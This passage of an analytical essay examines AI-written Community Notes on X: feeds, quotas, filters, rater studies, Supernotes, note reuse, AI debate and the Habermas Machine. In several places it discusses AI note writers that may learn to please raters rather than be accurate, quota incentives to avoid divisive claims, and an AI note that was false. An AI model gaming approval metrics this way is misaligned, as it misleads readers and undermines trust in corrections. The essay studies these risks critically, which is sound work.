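A disputed factual claim may be impossible to verify before the deadline. If British authorities had ordered platforms to remove the false Southport name as soon as it appeared, a three-hour limit would have expired about sixteen hours before police confirmed that the name was wrong. The platforms would have had to take the authorities' word. That order would have been right, but governments also have reasons to suppress true claims.

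SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* raises this concern about the Indian rules, which also give officials more power to order removals. A platform has three hours to comply with an order, but up to seven days to resolve a user's complaint. If it removes an accurate post by mistake and takes the full week to restore it, most of the people who would have seen it probably never will.

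## AI that writes notes for people to rate

Since September 2025, X has let AI note writers, programs that draft and submit notes, contribute to Community Notes, but only people can rate the drafts. Automatic removal, by contrast, takes the decision about a post away from people. By June 2026, one AI note writer, run by X's own Community Notes team, was writing just over half of all notes shown.

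Li and colleagues argued for this division of labour in 2025. Language models can research and draft notes quickly, and for far more posts than volunteers could cover. People are better at handling breaking news and niche subjects, and at judging how readers will understand a post. Under the proposal, all notes go into the same pool and the bridging algorithm selects which to show, whoever wrote them. Li and colleagues also warned that raters could get more notes than they can handle, AI could produce notes that are persuasive but wrong, human writers could lose interest, and notes could converge on one bland style.

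### Waiting for someone to doubt a post

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers have to choose from feeds of posts that X compiles from signs that users doubt them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes four feeds. A post can enter the largest after a single indirect sign, such as a user asking X's chatbot "@grok is this true?". It moves into smaller feeds as users explicitly request a note, and X gives weight to how well a requester's earlier requests turned out.

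| Feed | What gets a post in | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Views still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | 604 minutes | 31% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 32% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 36% |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 70% |

The view percentages use the six-hour halving rule from earlier. By the time a typical post reaches the smallest feed, it is ten hours old and has had more than two-thirds of its views. The largest feed is much faster, and a tenth of its posts arrive within nine minutes. But even the fastest AI writer can't start until someone has questioned the post.

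X limits which AI writers see posts early. A new writer sees only the smallest feed. To use the next two, it needs at least 100 notes and a good enough record with raters. For the largest, its helpful notes must also outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100 over 90 days. X is cautious because most posts in the largest feed don't need a note, and a careless program could give raters too many useless drafts.

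### From 683,000 posts to 946 notes

X's program, the Community Writer, first predicts which posts are likely to have a note shown on them, using each post's text, age, likes and reposts, and its author's history with Community Notes. It then works through the selected posts, giving priority to smaller feeds and the most promising posts, and taking the newest first within that order. If a backlog builds up, the older posts wait longest, and a note would do the least good on those.

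Two versions of Grok, X's language model, then research each post. One of them was trained on what raters have found helpful. Both can search the web and X, and can decline to write a note if the post seems fine or the sources are too weak. Each produces up to three drafts, and a smaller model picks the best.

The draft then has to pass several filters. One predicts whether raters will find it helpful. Another compares it with the program's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. For posts with pictures or video, a third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a video is old, for example, the cited page has to contain the same video.

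| Largest feed, 2–29 June 2026 | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Selected as promising | 116,649 |
| Given a draft | 76,787 |
| Given a note that passed the filters | 8,981 |
| Given a shown note | 946 |

The program got a note shown on about one in every 720 posts in this feed. Most of the others presumably needed no correction, but the selection also discarded some that did. The largest feed contained 73% of all posts on which a person's note was shown, and selection reduced that share to 56%, so the program skipped about a quarter of such posts in the feed.

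Independent developers use similar checks. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a bot that opens the page a draft cites and checks that the text supports the note, because language models often invent web addresses. Young added stronger filters after the bot produced too many mediocre notes.

After the Community Writer submits a note, it checks the new ratings every minute, counts them separately for raters on each side and in the middle of the viewpoint scale, and estimates whether the note can still succeed. It can delete a note after only three ratings if the estimate is very unfavourable, and applies a less extreme threshold from five ratings onwards. This saves raters from spending time on notes that are unlikely to succeed. It probably also deletes some good notes whose first few raters happened to be hostile, since the predictions are less accurate when there are few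 ratings.

### The quota

Before an AI writer can submit notes to raters, it has to pass tests on 50 trial notes. Nearly all the links must work, almost none of the notes may be abusive, and enough of them must resemble notes that raters have liked. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating.

X then limits how many notes each AI writer can submit a day, based mainly on its hit rate:

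hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all counted notes

Suppose raters have found 25 of a program's notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and 70 are undecided. The hit rate is (25 − 5) / 100, or 20%, which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. A rate of 15% allows 200, and 10% allows 50. Over a two-week period, X leaves undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings out of the calculation, so a program isn't penalized because too few people rated its work. X also stops a program from submitting more than five times its recent daily average. If raters find three of a program's last five decided notes unhelpful, its limit falls to five notes a day or fewer.

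This standard is demanding. On a similar count, human writers have an average of 10.4% of their notes rated helpful and 9.0% rated unhelpful, which gives a hit rate (helpful minus unhelpful) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

The quota also gives AI writers a reason to avoid divisive subjects. Suppose the program in the example writes 25 more notes, all accurate, on a claim like the one about Spencer Pratt's votes. If raters split and all 25 stay undecided, the hit rate falls to 20 / 125, or 16%, and the daily limit drops from 500 to 260. An operator who wants to publish as many notes as possible would do better to stick to scams, miscaptioned videos and other claims on which raters tend to agree.

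### The Community Writer's results

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of shown notes, but used only 22% of ratings. Everyone else's notes therefore needed nearly four times as many ratings for each one shown. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the program's note came first 60% of the time, excluding deleted notes. Its notes got 55% of all views of shown notes, slightly more than their 52% share of those notes.

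These figures come from the team that built the program, but the notes and ratings are public. The program does need fewer ratings, partly because it skips unpromising posts and withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. Volunteers still do the hardest work, which is writing and rating notes on contested claims.

With AI writers, X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before it admitted the first one. Much of the increase seems to be on posts that would otherwise have had no note, since 42% of the posts with a shown note in June had no note proposed by a person. Another 30% had none proposed by AI, so human writers still reach many posts that AI writers miss.

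### How raters judge AI notes

A fair comparison of AI and human notes needs notes on the same posts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote another 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes.

| Raters | Found the average AI note helpful | Found the average human note helpful |
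|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Centrist | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

Raters on both sides preferred the AI notes, and the bridging algorithm rewards that kind of agreement. Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes typically came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

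AI notes have a modest advantage over human notes. When the same rater judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. AI notes did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a much larger gap. In the seven months from September 2025, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the human figure includes notes on any post, and nearly 18% of those notes marked a post as *not* misleading, which AI writers can't do. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, which several users had already flagged, human notes also succeeded 18% of the time. So a good part of the gap probably comes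 from the choice of posts.

In both studies, raters who disliked an AI note often said that the post didn't need one. This was the reason in about half of the unfavourable ratings in R Street Institute's data. In one case, an AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Human note writers made this mistake less often in both studies.

### Why the results on speed differ

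The studies seem to disagree about whether AI writers are faster:

| Study | What it measured | AI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Wrote first, on shared posts | 34% | 66% |
| Li and Bakker | Median wait until shown | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Li and Bakker | Same, for notes written within an hour of each other | 4.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| R Street Institute | Median wait from submission to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
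| Miller and colleagues | First surviving note, on shared posts | 60% | 40% |

The results on who writes first differ because the two programs had different access to posts. Li and Bakker's program got a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then a person had often written a note. The Community Writer could use the largest feed in June 2026, so it often started much earlier. It was also compared with other AI writers, which mostly worked from the slower feeds.

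The R Street Institute timed notes from submission, so its result covers only the raters' part of the delay, not how early the notes were submitted. The raters' part was about the same for AI and human notes. Li and Bakker's figures are consistent with this. Their AI notes waited longer overall, but not when a person had written a note on the same post at about the same time. None of these differences in waiting time is statistically significant.

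AI writers can produce notes sooner, but raters don't judge those notes any faster. By a rough calculation, a post that enters the largest feed after 3.1 hours and waits another 6 for raters would have its note at about nine hours, with 35% of its views still to come. At the usual delay of 15.3 hours, 17% remain. For a post from the smallest feed, the same calculation gives 16 hours, which is no improvement.

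Most of the Community Writer's shown notes come from slower feeds. The largest feed supplied only about a quarter of the posts they appeared on, and most of the rest came from feeds where the typical post was nine or ten hours old.

Raters also seem to have become faster. The R Street Institute found that the median wait for a verdict fell from about 7.5 hours to 5 during its study, for both AI and human notes. Some of the drop may not be real, because recent notes that will take days to get a verdict aren't in the data yet.

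### Notes that people and AI revise together

In February 2026, X introduced a feature that lets people improve an AI draft instead of just accepting or rejecting it. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a "collaborative note". Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok either writes a new version or leaves it unchanged. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions written up to early May, on 10,600 posts.

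The suggestions improved the notes, with raters finding the final versions more helpful than the first drafts. Notes with seven or more versions improved most. Suggestions that challenged the note's main claim were among the most useful. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source, but hardly any that only expressed a value judgment.

X showed 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. If the 1.8% counts each version of a note separately, it somewhat understates how well the method works, because a post needs only one successful version. Even then, X showed a collaborative note on at most about 3% of the posts.

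The main problem was a lack of raters. A collaborative note attracted a median of five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note and 23 for a human note. X treats each new version as a new note that starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, with an adjustment based on people who rated both.

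The method may still be worth keeping for its coverage, because about three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note. These posts may also have been harder, which would explain part of the low success rate.

### Too many notes for the raters

Raters were already showing signs of overload in the first half of 2026, when the number of proposed notes rose by more than half and the number of ratings hardly changed. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings that a note usually needs to be shown. The Community Writer's filters and early deletions are a response to this shortage of ratings, and its low use of ratings suggests that they work. Without them, its drafts would have made the shortage far worse, since in the largest feed alone it drafted notes for more than eight times as many posts as it submitted notes on.

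Unnecessary notes also use up raters' time. The R Street Institute counted 277,282 ratings in which volunteers marked an AI note as unneeded. If each rating took a minute and a half, as the institute assumed, volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on these ratings.

The institute proposes sending raters first to notes from writers with a good record. It identified 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings and estimated that X would show 6,193 of them if enough people rated them. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because it applies the success rate among decided notes, about 89%, to all 7,040, and many notes stay undecided even with plenty of ratings. In Li and Bakker's study, X showed 29% of AI notes that had at least 50 ratings. At that rate, X would show about 2,100 of the 7,040 notes. This would still be a useful gain, but it would take at least 350,000 ratings if each note needed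 50.

Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes when the same claim reappears in a different form, so that people have fewer notes to rate. Meta similarly copies fact-checkers' ratings to matching posts. Li and colleagues also propose tools that help raters check a note, for example by having one AI system argue against it while another defends it.

### Errors that raters might like

The false note about the Boston protest footage, described at the start, came from an AI writer. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identifies the account as "Zesty Walnut Grackle" and reports that it later posted a correction with a screenshot of its own mistake. By mid-November 2025, the account had become the most prolific contributor since the start of September, with 1,143 published notes, according to Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025).

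Besides the Boston note, raters stopped an AI note that gave context for an event in September 2025 by claiming that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. These cases show that raters can catch obvious errors.

A well-written note with respectable sources and a subtle mistake would be harder to catch. There seems to be no independent count of such mistakes in the AI notes that were shown, but the reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study offer a clue. AI notes got more praise for their sources and fewer complaints about bias than human notes on the same posts. But raters who criticised a note called it incorrect about equally often, 24% of the time for AI notes and 23% for human notes. The AI notes seem to have done better on sourcing and tone, with no sign that they were more accurate.

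Raters' complaints may also be a poor guide to accuracy on hard claims. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that on harder claims, raters were slightly more likely to say that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect. The notes on hard claims may have been just as accurate but less complete, or raters may have missed errors because they didn't have time to research the claims.

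The Community Writer could make this problem worse, because it uses raters' approval as its standard at almost every step. Past ratings shape how it selects posts, writes notes and filters drafts, and current ratings determine its quota. If raters tend to like a certain kind of wrong note, the program will learn to write more notes of that kind. The exception is its screenshot filter, which checks pictures against sources, but this filter is also an AI model and can be wrong.

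### Whether people keep writing

AI had not driven human note writers away by March 2026. People wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during the R Street Institute's study, with no clear decline. But AI accounts wrote at most 13% of notes in any month of that period, so the study doesn't show whether people kept writing once AI's share grew.

The later figures suggest some decline in the number of human notes that X shows. Suppose X showed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived. An 86% increase would bring that to 186. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of the notes shown in September, as it did in June, all other writers, including other AI writers, wrote about 89. People's notes would then have fallen by at least 11%.

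That doesn't prove that AI discouraged human writers. The share of notes that X shows had been falling before the first AI writer arrived, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* found that many human writers were already leaving and new ones were replacing them. An AI note that appears first may also take the place of a human note that would have succeeded.

Miller and colleagues argue that if nobody adds a human note to a post that already shows an AI note, people must have found the AI note good enough. Some surely did, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because a program usually writes one first. Losing human writers would matter because they cover breaking news and other subjects where the programs are weak, and they often rate notes too.

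### One company on both sides

Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind such accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta had found that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers. This finding fits the figures from Miller and colleagues, who acknowledge that the Community Writer uses several accounts.

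X chooses which posts AI writers see, sets their quotas, runs the scoring algorithm and operates the most successful AI writer. It could favour its own program, or stop it from correcting certain people, without changing any ratings. This is a practical concern because X's owner, Elon Musk, has himself promoted false election claims. A mistake in one program could also affect half of all shown notes at once, and X would lose most of its recent gains if that program stopped working.

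Among the safeguards, the program gets posts through the same public interface as its competitors and must meet the same quota, according to Miller and colleagues. X has also published its code and prompts, and people still decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes being shown proves that people value them.

Human raters are a good defence against notes with an obvious slant, but not against gaps in coverage, because they can only rate notes that have been written. If the Community Writer produced no notes on a subject, people and other AI writers could still cover it, which is a strong reason to keep them active. Outsiders could also use the public data to check whether the program avoids particular accounts or topics, although they would have to allow for the many posts it skips for ordinary reasons.

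### An AI writer for the midterms

DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterm elections and found that drafting was rarely the hard part. The bot looks for requests for notes on posts about US elections. Several AI models then select posts, gather evidence, draft notes and check each other's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

Rumours about a specific event are much harder to check than simple claims, such as what time a polling place closes. If a video seems to show an election worker destroying ballots, someone has to find out where and when it was filmed and what the worker was doing. Often only local officials know, and on election day they are busy running the election.

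Even when officials have answered a rumour, DiResta's bot may not be able to read the answer. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors. Officials also post explanations on Facebook or X, where anyone can read them but a bot may need paid access. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

The remedy for this delay is to publish facts sooner, in a form that programs can read. During the 2020 election, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a "Rumor Control" page that quickly explained what was behind viral claims. CISA was in touch with local officials and had staff to write the explanations while those officials counted votes. A page like this would help an AI that writes notes more than a faster language model would.

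Accurate notes can still fail to get enough support from raters, even after the facts are available. Some of the notes that failed in the Spencer Pratt case were by AI writers. Better wording might win over a few more raters, and the R Street Institute found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But AI writers choose which posts to write notes on and have good reason to avoid the most divisive claims, so their higher rate may not extend to the election rumours that DiResta's bot was built to correct.

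## AI that predicts or mediates human judgment

Faster drafting doesn't give correction systems more people to judge the drafts. AI could save raters time by predicting how they would rate a note, applying an approved note to similar posts, or helping them check a note's claims. In group discussions, it can also draft statements that people with different views might accept.

All of these methods move some of the work from people to software. It helps to show how much judgment stays with people if we ask who chooses the question, who drafts the answer, who judges the draft, who decides whether to publish it, and who can reverse that decision.

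### A simulated jury

Many notes that never appear on X contain useful facts but have a one-sided tone or give only part of the context. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, tried to combine such notes into one that raters on both sides would accept. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a post, its undecided notes and the reasons raters gave for their ratings. It then writes 100 different drafts.
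2. A second model predicts how each member of a "jury", a random sample of real Community Notes raters, would rate each draft.
3. The bridging formula turns the predicted ratings into a helpfulness score.
4. Software removes drafts that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain links missing from the original notes. The highest-scoring draft left is the Supernote.

The prediction model generates the jurors' ratings without their involvement. It was trained on 2.1 million past ratings, and its only information about each juror is the viewpoint and leniency that X's algorithm has estimated. For each juror, it calculates the probability of each of the three possible ratings, then draws one at random using those probabilities. If it always recorded the most likely rating, a jury whose members each leaned slightly towards "helpful" would look unanimous.

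When a post had several notes, the simulated jury was right 70% of the time about which one real raters had scored highest, compared with about 36% for random guessing. When a post had more than three notes, the jury was right 49% of the time.

The researchers then recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 12 posts from a pool of 100, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75% of the time. Under X's formula, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24.

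Both averages are below the 0.40 that X normally requires. The Supernotes might still have reached 0.40 on X with more ratings, because each had only about five, and the formula pulls scores with few ratings towards zero. But the researchers had chosen posts on which the Supernote's predicted score was above 0.40, so the predictions may also have been too high.

When a system picks the draft with the highest predicted score out of 100, it tends to pick one that it has overrated. The model's predicted scores were off by 0.09 on average. If all 100 drafts were equally good and the errors were independent, the winner's predicted score would be about 0.28 too high. The true bias is probably much smaller, because drafts for one post are similar and the model makes many of the same errors in scoring them.

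The jury also seems to account for only part of the improvement, and combining the notes probably helped a good deal by itself. In a follow-up test, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen drafts from the same system and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. The drafts came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably write better ones.

Supernotes can't speed up the first draft, because they need notes that people have already written. In the experiment, the system used whatever notes were available an hour after the third note. The system could save much more time if X published Supernotes without waiting for people to rate them. De and colleagues suggest posting a Supernote as soon as its score passes a threshold, but don't make clear whether people would have to rate it first or the simulated jury alone would decide.

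A general-purpose chatbot is a weaker substitute for raters. *GitSearch* (2026), a study of AI-written notes, compared GPT-5.2's helpfulness ratings of 300 notes with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on human ratings.

### Training a writer on predicted ratings

Predicted ratings can also train the model that writes the notes. Li and colleagues call this "reinforcement learning from community feedback". The model writes a practice note, a second model predicts how various kinds of users would rate it, and the bridging formula turns those predictions into a reward. Over many rounds, the first model learns to write notes that get high rewards. The rewards come indirectly from people's past ratings, but nobody has to rate the practice notes.

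The writer could learn to produce bland notes. Suppose the predicted score is 0.45 for "Officials have not confirmed this claim" and 0.38 for a note that gives Spencer Pratt's actual vote count (both scores are invented). Training would favour the first note, although readers would learn more from the second. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research, though some of these experiments would presumably be bad notes.

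A more serious risk, as with X's Community Writer, is that the program learns to write what raters like even when it isn't true. There is some evidence that raters don't judge notes by appearance alone. Li and Bakker found that human notes with more citations got slightly better ratings, but the number of citations made practically no difference for AI notes. A program trained on millions of ratings might still discover subtler tricks that raise its ratings.

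*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies a method of the same name to research papers, using citations as the community's feedback. The method has a similar weakness, because widely cited papers can also be wrong.

A separate accuracy check would help. X already has one for collaborative notes, which are AI drafts that contributors help revise. According to De and colleagues' study of these notes, a language model estimates each draft's accuracy, and X rejects drafts that score low. But this means an AI judges accuracy before any rater sees the draft.

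### Reusing an approved note

A platform can reuse a verdict that people have already reached instead of predicting a new one. X does this for posts with the same picture or video, though in 2023 ProPublica found debunked images that carried a note on one post and none on another. Written claims are harder to match because people rephrase them.

*Community Notes Across Platforms* tested whether notes from X could be reused on Bluesky, a smaller social network. The researchers took 340 written claims that had received helpful notes on X and searched for them in 12.8 million Bluesky posts from two weeks in May and June 2026. They found 140 of the claims, with 916 matches between a claim and a post. In 48% of the matches, the note was already approved when the Bluesky post went up, so it could have appeared immediately. For the rest, the median wait would have been about 12 hours.

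The researchers counted a note as applicable if it addressed a claim, implication or missing context in the new post and would help keep a reasonable reader from being misled. A shared topic was not enough. For example, a note correcting today's temperature from 55°C to 47°C doesn't apply to a post that forecasts 55°C for tomorrow.

Their software first discards posts that have little in common with any note. For each remaining post, it finds the three closest notes and uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether any of them applies. At September 2026 prices, this cost about $151 per million posts, or roughly $140 a day for the Bluesky posts in the study. The researchers also built a prototype, CrossNote, that replies to matching Bluesky posts with the note from X.

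Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. The researchers checked 186 of the software's matches and found that only 135 (73%) were right. In one kind of mistake, the model matched a post like "That guy is only sorry because he got caught" to a note about a particular celebrity's apology, although the post named nobody. The two people who checked the matches also disagreed at first on 48 of the 186. Some of these disagreements came from careless reading, but many were about what the post meant or implied, which a better search method would not resolve.

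According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, when Meta's software finds posts identical or nearly identical to one with a note, Meta asks raters whether the note belongs on those too. It adds the note only if enough of them agree. An author who objects to a note can request another review by different contributors, and the note stays up during that review.

This can save a lot of work. In the earlier example of one claim in 50 versions, separate notes with ten ratings each would take 500 ratings. If one note got ten ratings and three people checked its match to each of the other 49 versions, the total would be 157 ratings and checks. Meta's rule covers only near-copies, though, so a reworded claim still needs a new note.

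An approved note can also go out of date, for instance when a court reverses a ruling. This matters less on the original post as time passes, because few people still see it. Automatic reuse would show the outdated note to new readers, so a platform should recheck an older note's sources before copying the note.

### Two AIs arguing over a note

AI can also help raters spot errors they would otherwise miss. Li and colleagues propose having two AIs argue over a note. The idea comes from AI safety research, where "debate" is a proposed way for people to supervise systems more knowledgeable than they are.

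The best recent evidence is from outside Community Notes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 58%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time.

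A rater who reads only the note is in much the same position as the people who heard one AI, so adding an opponent could be worthwhile. But the improvement looks smaller when compared with random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. After the debate, people were only eight points above that. They had started below 50% because the researchers designed the experiment so that about half of them would hold a false belief about the subject.

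An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested debate on claims about Covid-19 on which people already had strong opinions. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views and by 4.7% among sceptics. The smaller gain went to the people most likely to start out wrong, which is a serious limitation for a system that needs agreement from both sides.

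Debates also take time to read. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full debate is about 600 words and takes two and a half minutes to read. If an ordinary rating takes a minute and a half, as the R Street Institute assumed, a volunteer who read a debate before each rating would get through 15 notes an hour instead of 40. Platforms would do better to reserve debates for notes with complicated evidence or conflicting early ratings. No one seems to have published a trial of this on Community Notes.

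Groups may gain more than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, people in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected mistaken ones, but the opposite happened in diverse panels.

### The Habermas Machine

AI mediators are designed to help a group find a statement its members can support. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

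Members of a small group first write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements (for example, 32). Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the top statements.

The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members rank again. Finally, they choose between the winners of the two rankings. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

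The election compares statements in pairs. If three of five members prefer statement A to statement B, A beats B, however strongly the other two dislike A. This keeps people from gaining influence by exaggerating their feelings, as they could if the system added up how strongly each person supported a statement. But a majority can also win without support from anyone on the other side, which the bridging algorithm doesn't allow. Minorities have to rely on the drafts and the round of criticism to get their concerns into the text.

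*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people in the UK took part in the trial in April and May 2023. Just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tessler and colleagues report that revised statements got more approval than initial ones and that groups were less divided afterwards. When the original team repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample, views again converged on some topics.

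The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. This saves little time overall because participants do most of the reading, writing and ranking, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation doesn't reduce the time they spend. *Habermolt* proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would remove the delay, but people would no longer weigh the arguments themselves.

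Common ground can also be the wrong goal for factual corrections. People who disagree about the voting age can reasonably compromise, but if one group believes Pratt received no votes in the update and another knows he received 21,870, a statement halfway between them would be false. A mediator could still help by stating the facts in words that sceptics would accept. The trial's results on preference and agreement don't show whether the Habermas Machine can do this.

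An AI assistant can also leave participants in control of the wording. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other participant rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. With such an assistant, raters who disagree about a note might therefore become more civil without becoming more likely to approve it.

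Critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may make it harder for people to reason freely together. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, goal and voting rule each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, make a related criticism of ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. They found that the teams shared several assumptions but rarely stated them, and they encourage forms of participation from outside the technology industry.

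### Mapping opinion in large groups

Polis and Remesh handle much larger groups by having participants write short statements themselves and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes these displays as a way to promote consensus.

The method resembles the bridging algorithm, but a platform could also use such a map to learn why a correction is failing. For example, if both groups in the Los Angeles case had supported the statement "the first numbers on screen were incomplete", a note could have started from that statement.

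Tessler and colleagues point out that these tools work with votes on separate statements and make little use of the reasoning behind them. Two people may reject the same note because one distrusts the source and the other thinks the post is a joke, but their votes will look identical. A language model could read and sort written reasons from thousands of people, but it would also select which reasons to pass on.

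### How well the models predict minorities

A prediction model can be accurate on average and still do badly for a small group. Suppose it predicts 90% of ratings correctly for the nine-tenths of raters in the majority, but only 50% for the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is 86%, and that figure alone doesn't show that it gets half of the minority's ratings wrong.

The published results for Supernotes are averages of this kind. The model also describes each rater only by viewpoint and leniency scores, so it cannot represent a religious or ethnic minority as a group if its members are spread across the left–right scale. If a draft used a term that offended most of them, the simulated jury would reflect their objection only through the ratings of people with similar scores.

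The Habermas Machine has an advantage here because it predicts each person's rankings from that person's own words. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after criticism gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Some people would see this as protecting the minority, others as unfair to the majority. Minority influence on the text can therefore be strong even though the voting rule favours majorities. But "minority" here means people who held the less common opinion on a question, so the result is little evidence of how well the model predicts ethnic or religious minorities, or people who express themselves poorly in writing.

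An AI given a persona doesn't necessarily judge like the people it imitates, either. In the Covid-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with different beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Higher accuracy is useful for reaching correct verdicts, but a simulated sceptic that is right much more often than real sceptics is a poor guide to whether they will accept a note.

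### Who holds the judgment

The five questions give quite different answers for these methods:

| Method | Chooses the question | Drafts | Judges | Decides | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernotes | People who wrote the first notes | AI | Simulated jury, then perhaps raters | Score threshold | Raters, if X keeps collecting ratings |
| Writer trained on ratings | Users who flag posts, and X | AI | Raters | Bridging algorithm | Raters, for two weeks |
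| Note reuse on Meta | Contributors | Author of the original note | Contributors | Agreement among contributors | Contributors, including on appeal |
| CrossNote | Software | Author of the original note | AI, for the match | AI | Its operator |
| AI debate for raters | Note writers | Note writers | Raters | Bridging algorithm | Raters, for two weeks |
| Habermas Machine | Organisers | AI | AI shortlists, members rank | Members' vote | Members, in the next round |
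| Polis | Organisers and participants | Participants | Participants | Whoever runs the consultation | Whoever runs the consultation |

People can lose much of their influence even when they keep the final vote. Members of a Habermas Machine group can rank only the statements selected by its simulated election. If the model misjudges their preferences, they may never see the statement they would have liked best, although they can use their criticisms to request changes.

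Collaborative notes on X have a similar weakness. Raters judge each version, but Grok selects which of their suggestions go into the next one. It adopted almost none of the value judgments and only about 4% of the suggestions that objected to AI's role in Community Notes. Leaving such remarks out of a factual note is usually sensible, but it means that people who think a note frames the question badly can't put their own wording into it. They can only rate it down or write a separate note.

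The people who rate collaborative notes are also unusual. About 83% had already earned the right to write notes, and these raters had more polarised viewpoints than other raters. De and colleagues suggest inviting newer raters and making it clearer that written suggestions are optional.

### Extending judgment or replacing it

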